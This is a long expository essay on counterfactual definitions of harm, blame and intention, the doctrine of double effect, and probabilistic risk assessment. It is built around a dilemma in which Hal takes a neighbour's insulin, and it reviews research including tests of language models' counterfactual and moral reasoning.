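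Suppose a doctor treats only when benefit is at least three times as likely as harm. For the men in this example, the probability of benefit is 0.49 and the probability of harm is 0.21, so the doctor treats none of them, and 21% recover instead of the 49% who would have recovered with treatment. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. They add that learning more about the patient is better than calculating his chance of harm. In this example, letting each man choose would raise the recovery rate to 70%.

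This is a strong argument against a heavy penalty for harm, but it assumes that only the number of recoveries matters. A doctor who thinks that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one might accept somewhat fewer recoveries. The argument is also no reason to be indifferent between Richens's two treatments, since choosing the harmless one does not reduce the number of recoveries.

Dawid and Senn's deeper objection is that talk of what would have happened to a patient assumes a definite answer exists, which they think makes sense only if the world is fully deterministic. Even then, they argue, doctors have to work with the limited information they have.

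Other critics say that preferences about counterfactuals are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagined a game of Russian roulette in which the player must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. They showed that the more dangerous option can score higher under a utility function that gives half as much credit for a life saved by the safer one.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, use these numbers in a different example. A judge must either release an arrested person or require cash bail. Of those released, 5/6 are not arrested again before trial, compared with 6/7 of those on bail. If a person's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm done by the state could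 reasonably prefer release, although it leads to slightly more arrests.

Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided they are defined over everything that could have happened and not just what did. This answers the charge of incoherence, but measurement remains a problem. In general, data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate scores for each possible outcome. A penalty for harm depends on a combination of two outcomes, so it usually doesn't meet this condition.

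Comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives the following hypothetical results for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep a latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 are cured, with side effects (5) |
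| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop milder drug resistance (3) | 1/6 are cured, without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and the same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A clinic that switched treatments whenever this condition was met would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would have.

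The circle arises because the clinic counts the patients who are harmed without measuring how badly they are harmed, and because its standard of comparison changes with each switch. The average rank is 3.5 for all three treatments. Measuring every treatment against one fixed default would remove the circle, but the ranking could then depend on which default the clinic chose.

### Which default?

Changing the default can reverse which of Hal's options counts as harmful. If the default is waiting, taking the insulin harms Carla with probability 0.25. If the default is taking the insulin, doing so harms nobody, but waiting harms Hal with a probability between 0.59 and 0.75. Whether a household robot that stayed where it was harmed Hal or only failed to help him would therefore depend on the default its designers had chosen.

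Philosophers often use an example about golf clubs to illustrate the difference between harming someone and failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving his clubs to Robin but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, yet it seems odd to say that Batman harmed him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, avoid this result with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An event harms someone only if it leaves that person below this level. Robin has no reason to expect the clubs, so Batman's decision does not harm him. It might harm him if he were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season.

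Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip may harm a waiter in the United States, where waiters can reasonably expect one, but does no harm in a country where tips are unusual. They offer no general method for setting the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where two people disagree.

Preemption is a different problem. Suppose Hal takes Carla's insulin and she dies, but if he had waited, a burglar would have stolen it an hour later and she would have died anyway. Measured against that outcome, Hal did not harm her. Most people would still say that he did.

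Beckers and colleagues solve this by asking whether Hal's action was an actual cause of Carla's death. This test can hold some facts as they really were while changing the action. In reality, the burglar did not take the insulin. If that fact is held fixed and Hal waits, Carla lives, so Hal caused her death. Richens and colleagues get the same result by following only some of the causal paths from Hal's action to Carla's death, leaving out the one through the burglar. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the user choose whichever paths give the desired answer.

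They also criticise the use of a default action. Imagine a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the measured harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues can avoid this by using a placebo as the default, but the user then has to know which comparison matters before calculating the harm.

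Actual causation also produces odd results. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have fired instead. But the test holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, and on that assumption a rescue would have succeeded. Under this test, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

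The list of available actions can matter as much as the default, as a case about a self-driving car shows. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, but its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take control. It steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less badly than a collision would have. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, Beckers and colleagues count this as harm but not as "strict" harm, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him, and the harm becomes strict if alerting him is added to the list of actions.

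Neither definition specifies what Carla was entitled to expect or which actions Hal should have considered. A machine would need those moral judgements as inputs. Whether Hal deserves blame also depends on what he knew and intended.

### Advice that makes people wrong

A machine can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied systems that narrow the possible answers and require a person to choose from those that remain. A shorter list can raise average accuracy, but if it omits the correct answer, someone who would have found that answer alone cannot give it.

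Straitouri and colleagues measure how often a person who was right unaided would have been wrong with the system. Under the definition from Richens and colleagues, researchers would instead start with people who had used the system and estimate how they would have done alone. A hospital would then have to put a system into use, and perhaps harm patients, to find out how harmful it was. With the newer measure from Straitouri and colleagues, it can start with decisions doctors have already made on their own.

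To calculate the harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that someone who finds the correct answer in a long list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it. The harm is then the share of cases in which the person was right without help but the shorter list leaves out the correct answer. Nobody can check this assumption, because nobody can observe how one person would respond to both lists at the same moment. A weaker assumption about average success rates can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

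They tested the method on noisy photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories. At the noise level they studied most closely, people working alone were right about 77% of the time. The lists of options came from five image classifiers with accuracies between 69% and 85%. Any system that could remove options caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1% of all decisions. A second dataset, from 2,751 people who had actually used such lists, showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

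A tool that showed an ethics committee only a few options or precedents could do similar damage by leaving out the one that would have persuaded its members. Such harms would be harder to count than those with photographs, which have known labels, because the committee would first have to agree on which of its unaided decisions had been right.

### How well language models handle "what if"

A language model asked whether Hal harmed Carla is given no equations and must work out the causes from the story. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses computer programs with a hidden number to test whether models can carry out all three steps. In a simplified version, a program that adds a hidden number to its input was given 1 and returned 5. To find what it would have returned for 3, the model must infer that the hidden number was 4, change the input to 3 and calculate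 7.

If the question reveals the hidden number, the solver can skip the first step. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, were 25–40% less accurate when the number stayed hidden. They could usually run the code but often failed to work out the hidden number from the observed result.

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained smaller models in two ways. Imitating a stronger model's worked solutions helped with familiar kinds of program but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy on unfamiliar programs by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and also helped with word problems. Training therefore seems able to correct at least part of the weakness.

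Recent models often answer more than 90% of questions correctly on CLadder, an older test that generates yes-or-no questions about causes, including counterfactual ones. These scores are less informative than they look. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found shortcuts in the questions. For example, a model can answer many questions about a treatment's average effect by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease".

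A random forest, a simple statistical method that does no causal reasoning, reached 87% accuracy using superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what. This left the questions without a unique answer, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that did well on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions. Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models had learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

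Questions about people rarely include a list of probabilities. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) posed 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. They graded each answer on whether it stated its causal links clearly, kept to the premise and covered the important mechanisms. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1%. Common faults included leaving out causal steps and reverting from the premise to the world as it is.

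The grader was GPT-5.4, which may have favoured a model from its own family. All six models also stated causal links more clearly in answers about science and technology than in those about history and society. GPT-5.5 scored 72.8% on the first group and 57.4% on the second. Hal's case involves both kinds of question, since it depends on how long a person can live without insulin and on whether Carla would have shared hers if he had been able to ask.

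All of these models now have successors, which may do better. Designers can divide the work, with a language model writing the equations and an ordinary program calculating the counterfactual. This would prevent errors in the calculation, but the answer would still be wrong if the language model wrote the wrong equation for what Carla would have done.

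## Blame, intention and the doctrine of double effect

If Hal takes Carla's insulin to stay alive and she dies, most people would blame him less than a burglar who took it to sell. Carla suffers the same harm in both cases, so the amount of harm cannot explain the difference. Judging conduct also requires knowing what people could have foreseen, what else they could have done and what they were trying to achieve.

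*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses counterfactuals to calculate blame and intention. It represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities over structural causal models, and the agent's preferences as a utility for each outcome.

### Degrees of blame

Their measure of blame starts with how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome. If *a* is the action, *a′* an alternative and φ the outcome, then

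δ = max{0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)}.

They reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max{0, c(a′) − c(a)}) / N.

Here *c* is the cost of an action to the agent, such as effort or danger, and N is a number greater than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less a high cost reduces blameworthiness. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

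In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths and, provided that pulling the lever costs no more than doing nothing, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling it would injure the agent, at a cost of 3, blameworthiness for the sixth death falls by an amount that depends on the parameter N. It falls to 0.8 × 7/10 = 0.56 if N is 10, and to 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 if N is 4. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of this reduction is somewhat subjective, so choosing N requires a moral judgement.

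Taking the insulin raises Carla's chance of dying from 0 to 0.25, so Hal's blameworthiness for her death is at most 0.25. Waiting would raise his own chance of dying by 0.59. If that counts as a cost, with his life worth 1 and N also set to 1, his blameworthiness falls to 0.25 × 0.41, or about 0.10. If a household robot could have fetched the insulin at no cost to itself but didn't, its blameworthiness for Hal's death would be 0.59. These figures depend only on the probability of each outcome under each action, so they don't require the unidentifiable quantity *q*, which left the harm to Hal uncertain.

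Someone can have a high degree of blameworthiness without having acted wrongly. On this definition, a person who diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

Someone must also choose which probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe that it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. In such cases Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had, which requires a standard for how much a careful doctor reads.

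### What someone intends

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intention by considering whether the agent would still have acted if the action had made no difference to a given outcome. They suppose that the outcome the action would produce will happen whatever the agent does. If some alternative is then at least as good for the agent as the action, the agent intended to affect the outcome.

Suppose that Hal values his life and Carla's at 1 each. The table gives the expected value of his two choices.

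| What stays fixed | Take the insulin | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| Hal's fate, as if he had taken the insulin | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Carla's fate, as if he had taken the insulin | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Hal would prefer to wait if his own survival did not depend on the choice, so he intends to affect his survival. He would still take the insulin if the only change were that Carla's fate did not depend on the choice, so he does not intend her death.

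The test needs refining for people with more than one sufficient motive. Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death alone would be reason enough for him. If only one death is fixed, he still has the other as a reason, so a simple test would imply that he intended neither. The full definition allows several outcomes to be fixed together and uses the smallest group that removes his reason to act. That group contains both deaths, so he intended both.

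### When no one person could have changed the outcome

Ten members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and each is certain that the other nine will fire. No soldier's choice changes the prisoner's chance of dying, so each has zero blameworthiness. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) finds it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible in such a case.

According to Beckers, people are responsible for an outcome if their action caused it and they believed that another action would have done one of two things:

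- made the outcome less likely
- left it equally likely, but made them less likely to be a cause of it

A soldier who held fire would not have saved the prisoner but would not have killed him either, so each soldier who fires is responsible. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to α times the increase in the probability of causing it. For a soldier whose shot is certain to be one of the causes, this is 0 + α × 1 = α. The definition does not specify the value of α.

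Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a blameworthiness of zero when the outcome was certain, but doubt that anyone is ever in that position. Even if each soldier saw a 1% chance that the others would all fail, however, the figure would rise only to 0.01, which seems far too low for shooting someone. They also suggest treating a group as a single agent. The squad could have spared the prisoner, so its blameworthiness is high, but they leave open how to divide it among the members. Beckers's account handles this example better because it applies to each soldier directly.

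Beckers gives priority to preventing the outcome over not causing it. In one example, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on, and an assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a partner will turn on the first. Turning on the second raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. It also lowers the chance that the assassin's choice will be a cause from 0.6 to 0.4, because of how the detonators are wired. An assassin who wanted only to avoid causing the explosion would therefore turn on the second switch, even though this makes the explosion certain.

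The two accounts also use different tests of causation. Suppose A loads a gun for B, who does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not. Halpern's test counts A's loading as part of a cause, since the prisoner would have lived if A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger. Beckers's test does not, because loading a gun that nobody fires contributes nothing to the death.

### Means and side effects

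People often judge a harm more severely when it is the means to a good result than when it is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect, which Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, traces to Catholic theology, makes this distinction a condition of acting permissibly. In a common version, an action with good and bad effects is permissible if:

- the action is not forbidden in itself
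- the good effects outweigh the bad ones by enough
- the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones
- the bad effects are not the means to the good ones

A counterfactual can separate means from side effects. If the good would still have come about without the harm, the harm was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

Two standard cases involve a trolley heading for five people. In the first, someone can switch it to a side track, where it will hit one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a person in front of it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added a third, in which the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop.

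| Case | Harm | Would the good come about without it? | Role of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Trolley hits the person on the side track | Yes, it has already left the main track | Side effect |
| Push | Trolley hits the person pushed | No, it would continue to the five | Means |
| Loop | Trolley hits the person on the loop | No, it would return to the five | Means |
| Lost Insulin | Carla dies | Yes, Hal would still have the insulin | Side effect |

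The doctrine permits the switch and forbids the push, as most people do. It also forbids diverting the trolley onto the loop, which many philosophers would allow. For such cases, Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which can permit a harm that serves as a means if the agent does not intend it.

### The doctrine as a computer program

In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya use logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules, to express the test for means. Their procedure has the same three steps as a structural causal model but uses no probabilities. If lightning has started a fire in a dry forest, for example, the procedure keeps the forest dry, removes the lightning and checks whether there is still a fire.

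Pereira and Saptawijaya ran a prototype on classic dilemmas, including the trolley cases, and compared its results with the verdicts philosophers had drawn from the doctrines of double and triple effect. Their results show that rules can express the difference between the two doctrines, once a person has written them for each case. Pereira and Saptawijaya do not defend either doctrine or claim to resolve the dilemmas.

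*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) argues that simpler logics misrepresent beliefs and intentions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of a knife is the killer, but not that Moe, who owns the knife, is the killer. A simpler logic lets a program replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. The paper uses a richer logic that blocks this substitution and has separate operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

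To test whether a harm is a means, their program deletes everyone and everything involved in the harm from its description of the world. They simulated the switch and push cases with two people in danger instead of five. Diverting the trolley still saves the two when the program deletes the person on the side track, but nothing stops the trolley when it deletes the person who would be pushed. The program therefore permitted the switch and rejected the push, and the two cases differed only on the condition about means. Each case needed fewer than 40 formulas, and no step took much more than a second.

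In *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2018), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added the condition that the agent would rather not be in the dilemma. The program has to prove that the agent wants the situation to be different and believes that it would then act differently. These proofs took 0.8 and 8.4 seconds. To prove a counterfactual, the program searches for a set of its existing statements that is consistent with the supposition and, together with it, implies the conclusion. In the worst case it must try every possible set, and each additional statement doubles the number of sets. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also tried the method on 16 problems with 2 to 15 premises, and it proved the true counterfactuals in 2.5 seconds on average.

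The condition about intention was easy to meet in these simulations because the programmers told the agent that it ought to save the two people, and the logic turns a known obligation into an intention. Intentions are harder to check in real systems. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Someone who saw only what the systems did could not tell them apart. Asking a system to state its intentions would help only if it answered honestly.

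Their program also cannot handle uncertainty, which Hal's case requires. Even if it could work with averages, Hal would fail the doctrine because the benefit is too small, not because of means or intentions. They set the required margin at half a life for the trolley cases, while taking the insulin saves on average only 0.34 more lives than waiting.

Programs can also apply the doctrine without counterfactuals. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia used the trolley problem to test a program with a different model of causation.

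### Verdicts that depend on the description

A person pushed in front of a trolley stops it whether or not he dies. If the harm is defined as his death, the counterfactual test classes it as a side effect, because the five people on the track would have lived without it. If the harm is defined as the trolley hitting him, the test classes it as a means.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem with intention in the loop case. If their model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and the person dying, an agent who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends the death. They suggest using the single variable when the agent cannot imagine the collision without the death. The principle is sensible, but it requires information about how the agent sees the situation, and it could excuse people who avoid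 thinking about what they are doing.

Carla's death does not help Hal, but her loss of the insulin is how he survives. If a modeller lists that loss as a harm in its own right, Hal is using a harm as a means, and the doctrine forbids him to take the insulin even if Carla has plenty.

Deleting the person avoids the puzzle about the push, because an absent person can neither be hit nor die. But it makes the result depend on how the program refers to things. If the program records the medicine as "Carla's insulin", deleting Carla also deletes the insulin. Hal then can't survive by taking it, so the program classifies Carla's death as a means. If the program records the medicine as a bottle in the house next door, it classifies her death as a side effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is imperfect and gives less intuitive results when the two effects involve the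 same objects.

Later systems still rely on a person to describe the dilemma. Juno, which Dennis discusses, includes double effect among several ethical theories. Its model must contain exactly one expression for what brings about each consequence, and the program uses those expressions to decide which actions are permissible. A designer could at least describe each dilemma in several reasonable ways and have the machine ask for help when the verdicts differ.

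### Norms and the danger of circularity

Moral norms also affect which alternatives people think about. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, participants read about a university department where assistants may take pens from the front desk but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take a pen, and soon there are none left to write down an important message. Participants blamed the shortage on the professor more than on the assistant.

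Jonathan Kominsky and Jonathan Phillips studied such effects in *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019). They found that people's judgements about causes closely matched their judgements about which alternatives were relevant, and that making an alternative more relevant changed their causal judgements. People seem to find it more natural to imagine the professor following the rule than to imagine the assistant leaving a pen that assistants were allowed to take. Pereira and Saptawijaya likewise note that after a bad outcome, people tend to imagine that whatever was abnormal had not happened.

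This is a problem for deriving moral judgements from counterfactuals. If people choose the counterfactuals partly by looking for wrongdoing, the derivation already depends on a moral judgement.

One of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples contains such an input. Someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. The person values these options at 8.5, 9 and 0, and saves George. Under the definition, the person intends only to save George if the comparison is with doing nothing, but also intends to protect the shoes if the comparison includes saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would include that option because society regards it as the moral choice.

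A defender can reply that a machine need not share people's habits of attention and can compare an action with every available alternative, as the definition of blameworthiness requires. This removes the bias in which alternatives come to mind, but someone still has to list them.

Another reply is that the norm used as an input can differ from the verdict. Everyone in the department knew the rule about pens before the supply ran out, so using the rule to decide who caused the shortage need not be circular. This reply works when people agree on the norm and dispute only how it applies. It does not help with Hal, because the dispute is over whether the norm against taking other people's property holds in his situation.

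Beckers's account suggests a third reply, that some apparent effects of norms come from what people expected. Suppose one assassin fires on 90% of occasions and another on 10%, each knows this about the other, and either shot would kill. On one occasion both fire. The first could expect that holding fire would save the victim with probability 0.9, and the second only with probability 0.1, so the first is more responsible. If both shots are needed to kill, the second is more responsible. Beckers cites experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado in which people's judgements followed both patterns. This explains the effects of norms about what usually happens, but not why breaking a rule about pens should matter.

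### Holding patients responsible without penalising them

People who agree on who is responsible may still disagree about what should follow. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) examined both questions in language models. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each model answered as a simulated participant in ten separate sessions for every version of the story, and the researchers compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

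In the stories, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or, in some versions, ate badly.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behaviour? (1 to 5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Would it be unfair to decide by B's behaviour? (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| How often does A get the kidney? | 67.6% | 9.4% with reasoning, 24.7% without |

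Most configurations nearly always chose at random between the patients, but Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people. Random choice also dominated in stories about lung cancer treatment and hip replacement.

Hosseini and colleagues read the models' written reasoning in cases where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random. Most of it acknowledged B's responsibility but put fairness or equal treatment first. Turning on extended reasoning made most models rate B as more responsible, but it did not make them more likely to favour A.

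What B could have known also affected the models' judgements more than people's. Without extended reasoning, the models gave A the kidney in 37.4% of trials when B had known the risks, but in 12.6% when B had neither known them nor had easy access to the information. People's ratings of responsibility hardly changed. Here the models' judgements are closer than people's to the definitions of blame from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and from Beckers, both of which depend on what a person believed or should have believed.

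Hosseini and colleagues say they describe the gap without endorsing the human pattern, since there is no consensus that behaviour should affect who gets treatment. But they also call the models' failure to turn judgement into action a deficit, which assumes that responsibility ought to affect the decision. A doctor can consistently believe that a smoker is responsible for an illness and that hospitals should not ration care by blame, so a model that judges someone responsible but ignores this when allocating treatment is not making an error of reasoning. Ignoring it would be a fault in a system meant to predict the public's choices, although the comparison group came mainly from Western, educated populations, and other groups might choose differently.

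In a system that gives advice, the greater risk is that users will misunderstand it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that if a model's output describes a patient as responsible, a clinician may expect its recommendation to reflect that. The output should therefore state the principle of equal treatment behind the recommendation, so that a hospital with a different policy can reject the recommendation. Nearly a third of participants in the earlier study preferred a random choice, so always recommending one means taking a side on a question that divides the public.

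## Risk assessment and its moral limits

Hal has to choose before anyone knows whether Carla will need her insulin. Probabilistic risk assessment suits choices like this because it describes each option by all its possible outcomes. Most of the moral difficulty lies in turning that description into a verdict.

### Three questions about risk

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the method its best-known definition. To ask about a risk is to ask what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The answers form a set of triplets,

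R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequences. The definition keeps the scenarios apart. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths have the same expected value, but they are different sets of triplets and few people would regard them as the same risk.

Reactor engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment because they had almost no serious accidents from which to estimate the risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1957 US government report simply called major accidents "highly improbable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates the first full use of the method to its own *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

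Engineers estimate the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common failures. They use fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to its parts, to calculate the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. If the system fails only when two parts both fail, and those failures are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. If either failure is enough, they can add the probabilities, which is nearly exact when both are small.

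A fault tree could supply Carla's 0.25 chance of dying. Suppose she dies only if she needs a dose before Hal can replace hers and she cannot get one elsewhere. If these two events are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, the result is 0.25.

### Hal's choice as an event tree

The table shows the event tree for each of Hal's options. The numbers in brackets are branch probabilities, and multiplying them along a row gives the probability of that outcome.

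| Choice | First branch | Second branch | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal dies in the first hour (0.6) | – | 0.60 | 1 |
| Wait | Hal survives the first hour (0.4) | Hal dies in the second (0.6) | 0.24 | 1 |
| Wait | Hal survives the first hour (0.4) | Hal survives the second (0.4) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Take | Hal lives (0.75) | Carla lives (0.8) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Take | Hal lives (0.75) | Carla dies (0.2) | 0.15 | 1 |
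| Take | Hal dies (0.25) | Carla lives (0.6) | 0.15 | 1 |
| Take | Hal dies (0.25) | Carla dies (0.4) | 0.10 | 2 |

The expected number of deaths, which is the sum of each possible number of deaths multiplied by its probability, is 0.84 if Hal waits and 0.50 if he takes the insulin. In Kolker and colleagues' model, Hal can also wait an hour and then take the insulin if he is still alive.

| Plan | Hal's chance of dying | Carla's chance of dying | Expected deaths |
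|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the delivery | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Wait an hour, then take | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Take now | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A machine that minimised expected deaths would take the insulin now. But the total of 0.50 does not show who bears the risk. Half of it falls on Carla, who was in no danger and had not agreed to any risk. If Hal could instead swallow an untested medicine with a 0.5 chance of killing him, the total would be the same, but nobody could complain that he had endangered a neighbour.

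### Consent and the distribution of risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who discusses such problems in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), has used the example of a gas leak at a chemical factory. The managers can either send in the only available repairman, who would have a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.001 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send the repairman and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson does not think this comparison settles the matter, since a reasonable person might refuse to sacrifice one individual to lower the total.

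Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them. Without exceptions, this right would rule out driving and most other activities. He therefore allows someone to impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each benefits from being able to drive.

We can apply this test to Hal and Carla. Suppose that the people with diabetes in their street agreed that anyone whose life was in danger could use a neighbour's supply. In each emergency, a member who was equally likely to be the person in need or the owner would have a 0.42 chance of dying without the agreement (half of 0.84) and a 0.25 chance with it. The agreement would benefit her, but not a careful member who expected to be the one in need in fewer than about 30% of emergencies, because her risk without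 it would be below 0.25.

Carla has made no such agreement. Hal might argue that she would have accepted one, but a robot that acted on this argument would replace her consent with a guess.

In practice, people treat chosen and imposed risks differently. Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, point out that society accepts a risk of injury in professional boxing that it would never accept on public transport. An assessment can account for this by reporting the risk to each person and, separately, whether that person agreed to it. The decision-maker must still judge how much the lack of consent matters.

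An earlier analysis of the dilemma, *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks*, handles Carla's position with a condition instead of a number. Hal should not value his own life above hers, so he may take the insulin only if he replaces it before she needs it. This rule is sensible when Hal knows he can replace it in time. In the version with probabilities, he cannot know this, so someone must decide how sure he needs to be.

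### Putting unlike harms on one scale

A count of expected deaths leaves out everything else, including that Hal would enter Carla's house, use up her property and ignore her wishes. To include these in the total, someone has to express them as a number of deaths. Taking the insulin results in 0.34 fewer expected deaths, so it remains the better choice unless the theft itself is at least as bad as 0.34 of a death. Few people would think a theft is that bad, but many would deny that the comparison makes sense.

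The calculation can include the lack of consent as an extra weight, much as it did harm aversion. If a death Hal imposes on Carla counts *w* times as much as his own, waiting is the better choice when *w* exceeds 2.36. Records of past emergencies could not establish whether *w* should be 1 or 3.

A designer can avoid exchange rates by ranking the harms. Kolker and colleagues tried this in a longer version of the dilemma. When they ranked Carla's life first, no risk to her was permissible, so Hal had to stay at home. When they ranked Hal's life first, any chance of saving him justified endangering her. Under a strict ranking, the lower-ranked harm therefore matters only when the options are tied on the higher-ranked one.

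Safety engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, sets requirements according to how often a hazard arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be. Johnsen and colleagues note that it defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts" but gives little guidance on what those concepts are. They contrast this with Vision Zero, a road safety policy that treats no death or serious injury as acceptable. They suggest that manufacturers should have to justify every remaining risk and plan to reduce it. This would show outsiders which judgements the manufacturer had made, though it would not produce an agreed scale.

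### Prohibitions when the outcome is uncertain

Some people hold that certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they do. Hal's case is difficult for them because taking the insulin might kill Carla but is not certain to. The strictest response is to forbid any act that has any chance of breaking such a rule. Kolker and colleagues describe an absolute rule against lawbreaking that an option violates if even one of its possible outcomes does. A similar rule against killing would forbid every car journey, because any journey could cause a fatal accident.

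A more practical rule would forbid an action only if its chance of killing an innocent person exceeded a limit, such as 5%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued against such limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Shooting him is permissible if he means to kill them and forbidden if he is innocent, but nobody is certain which is true.

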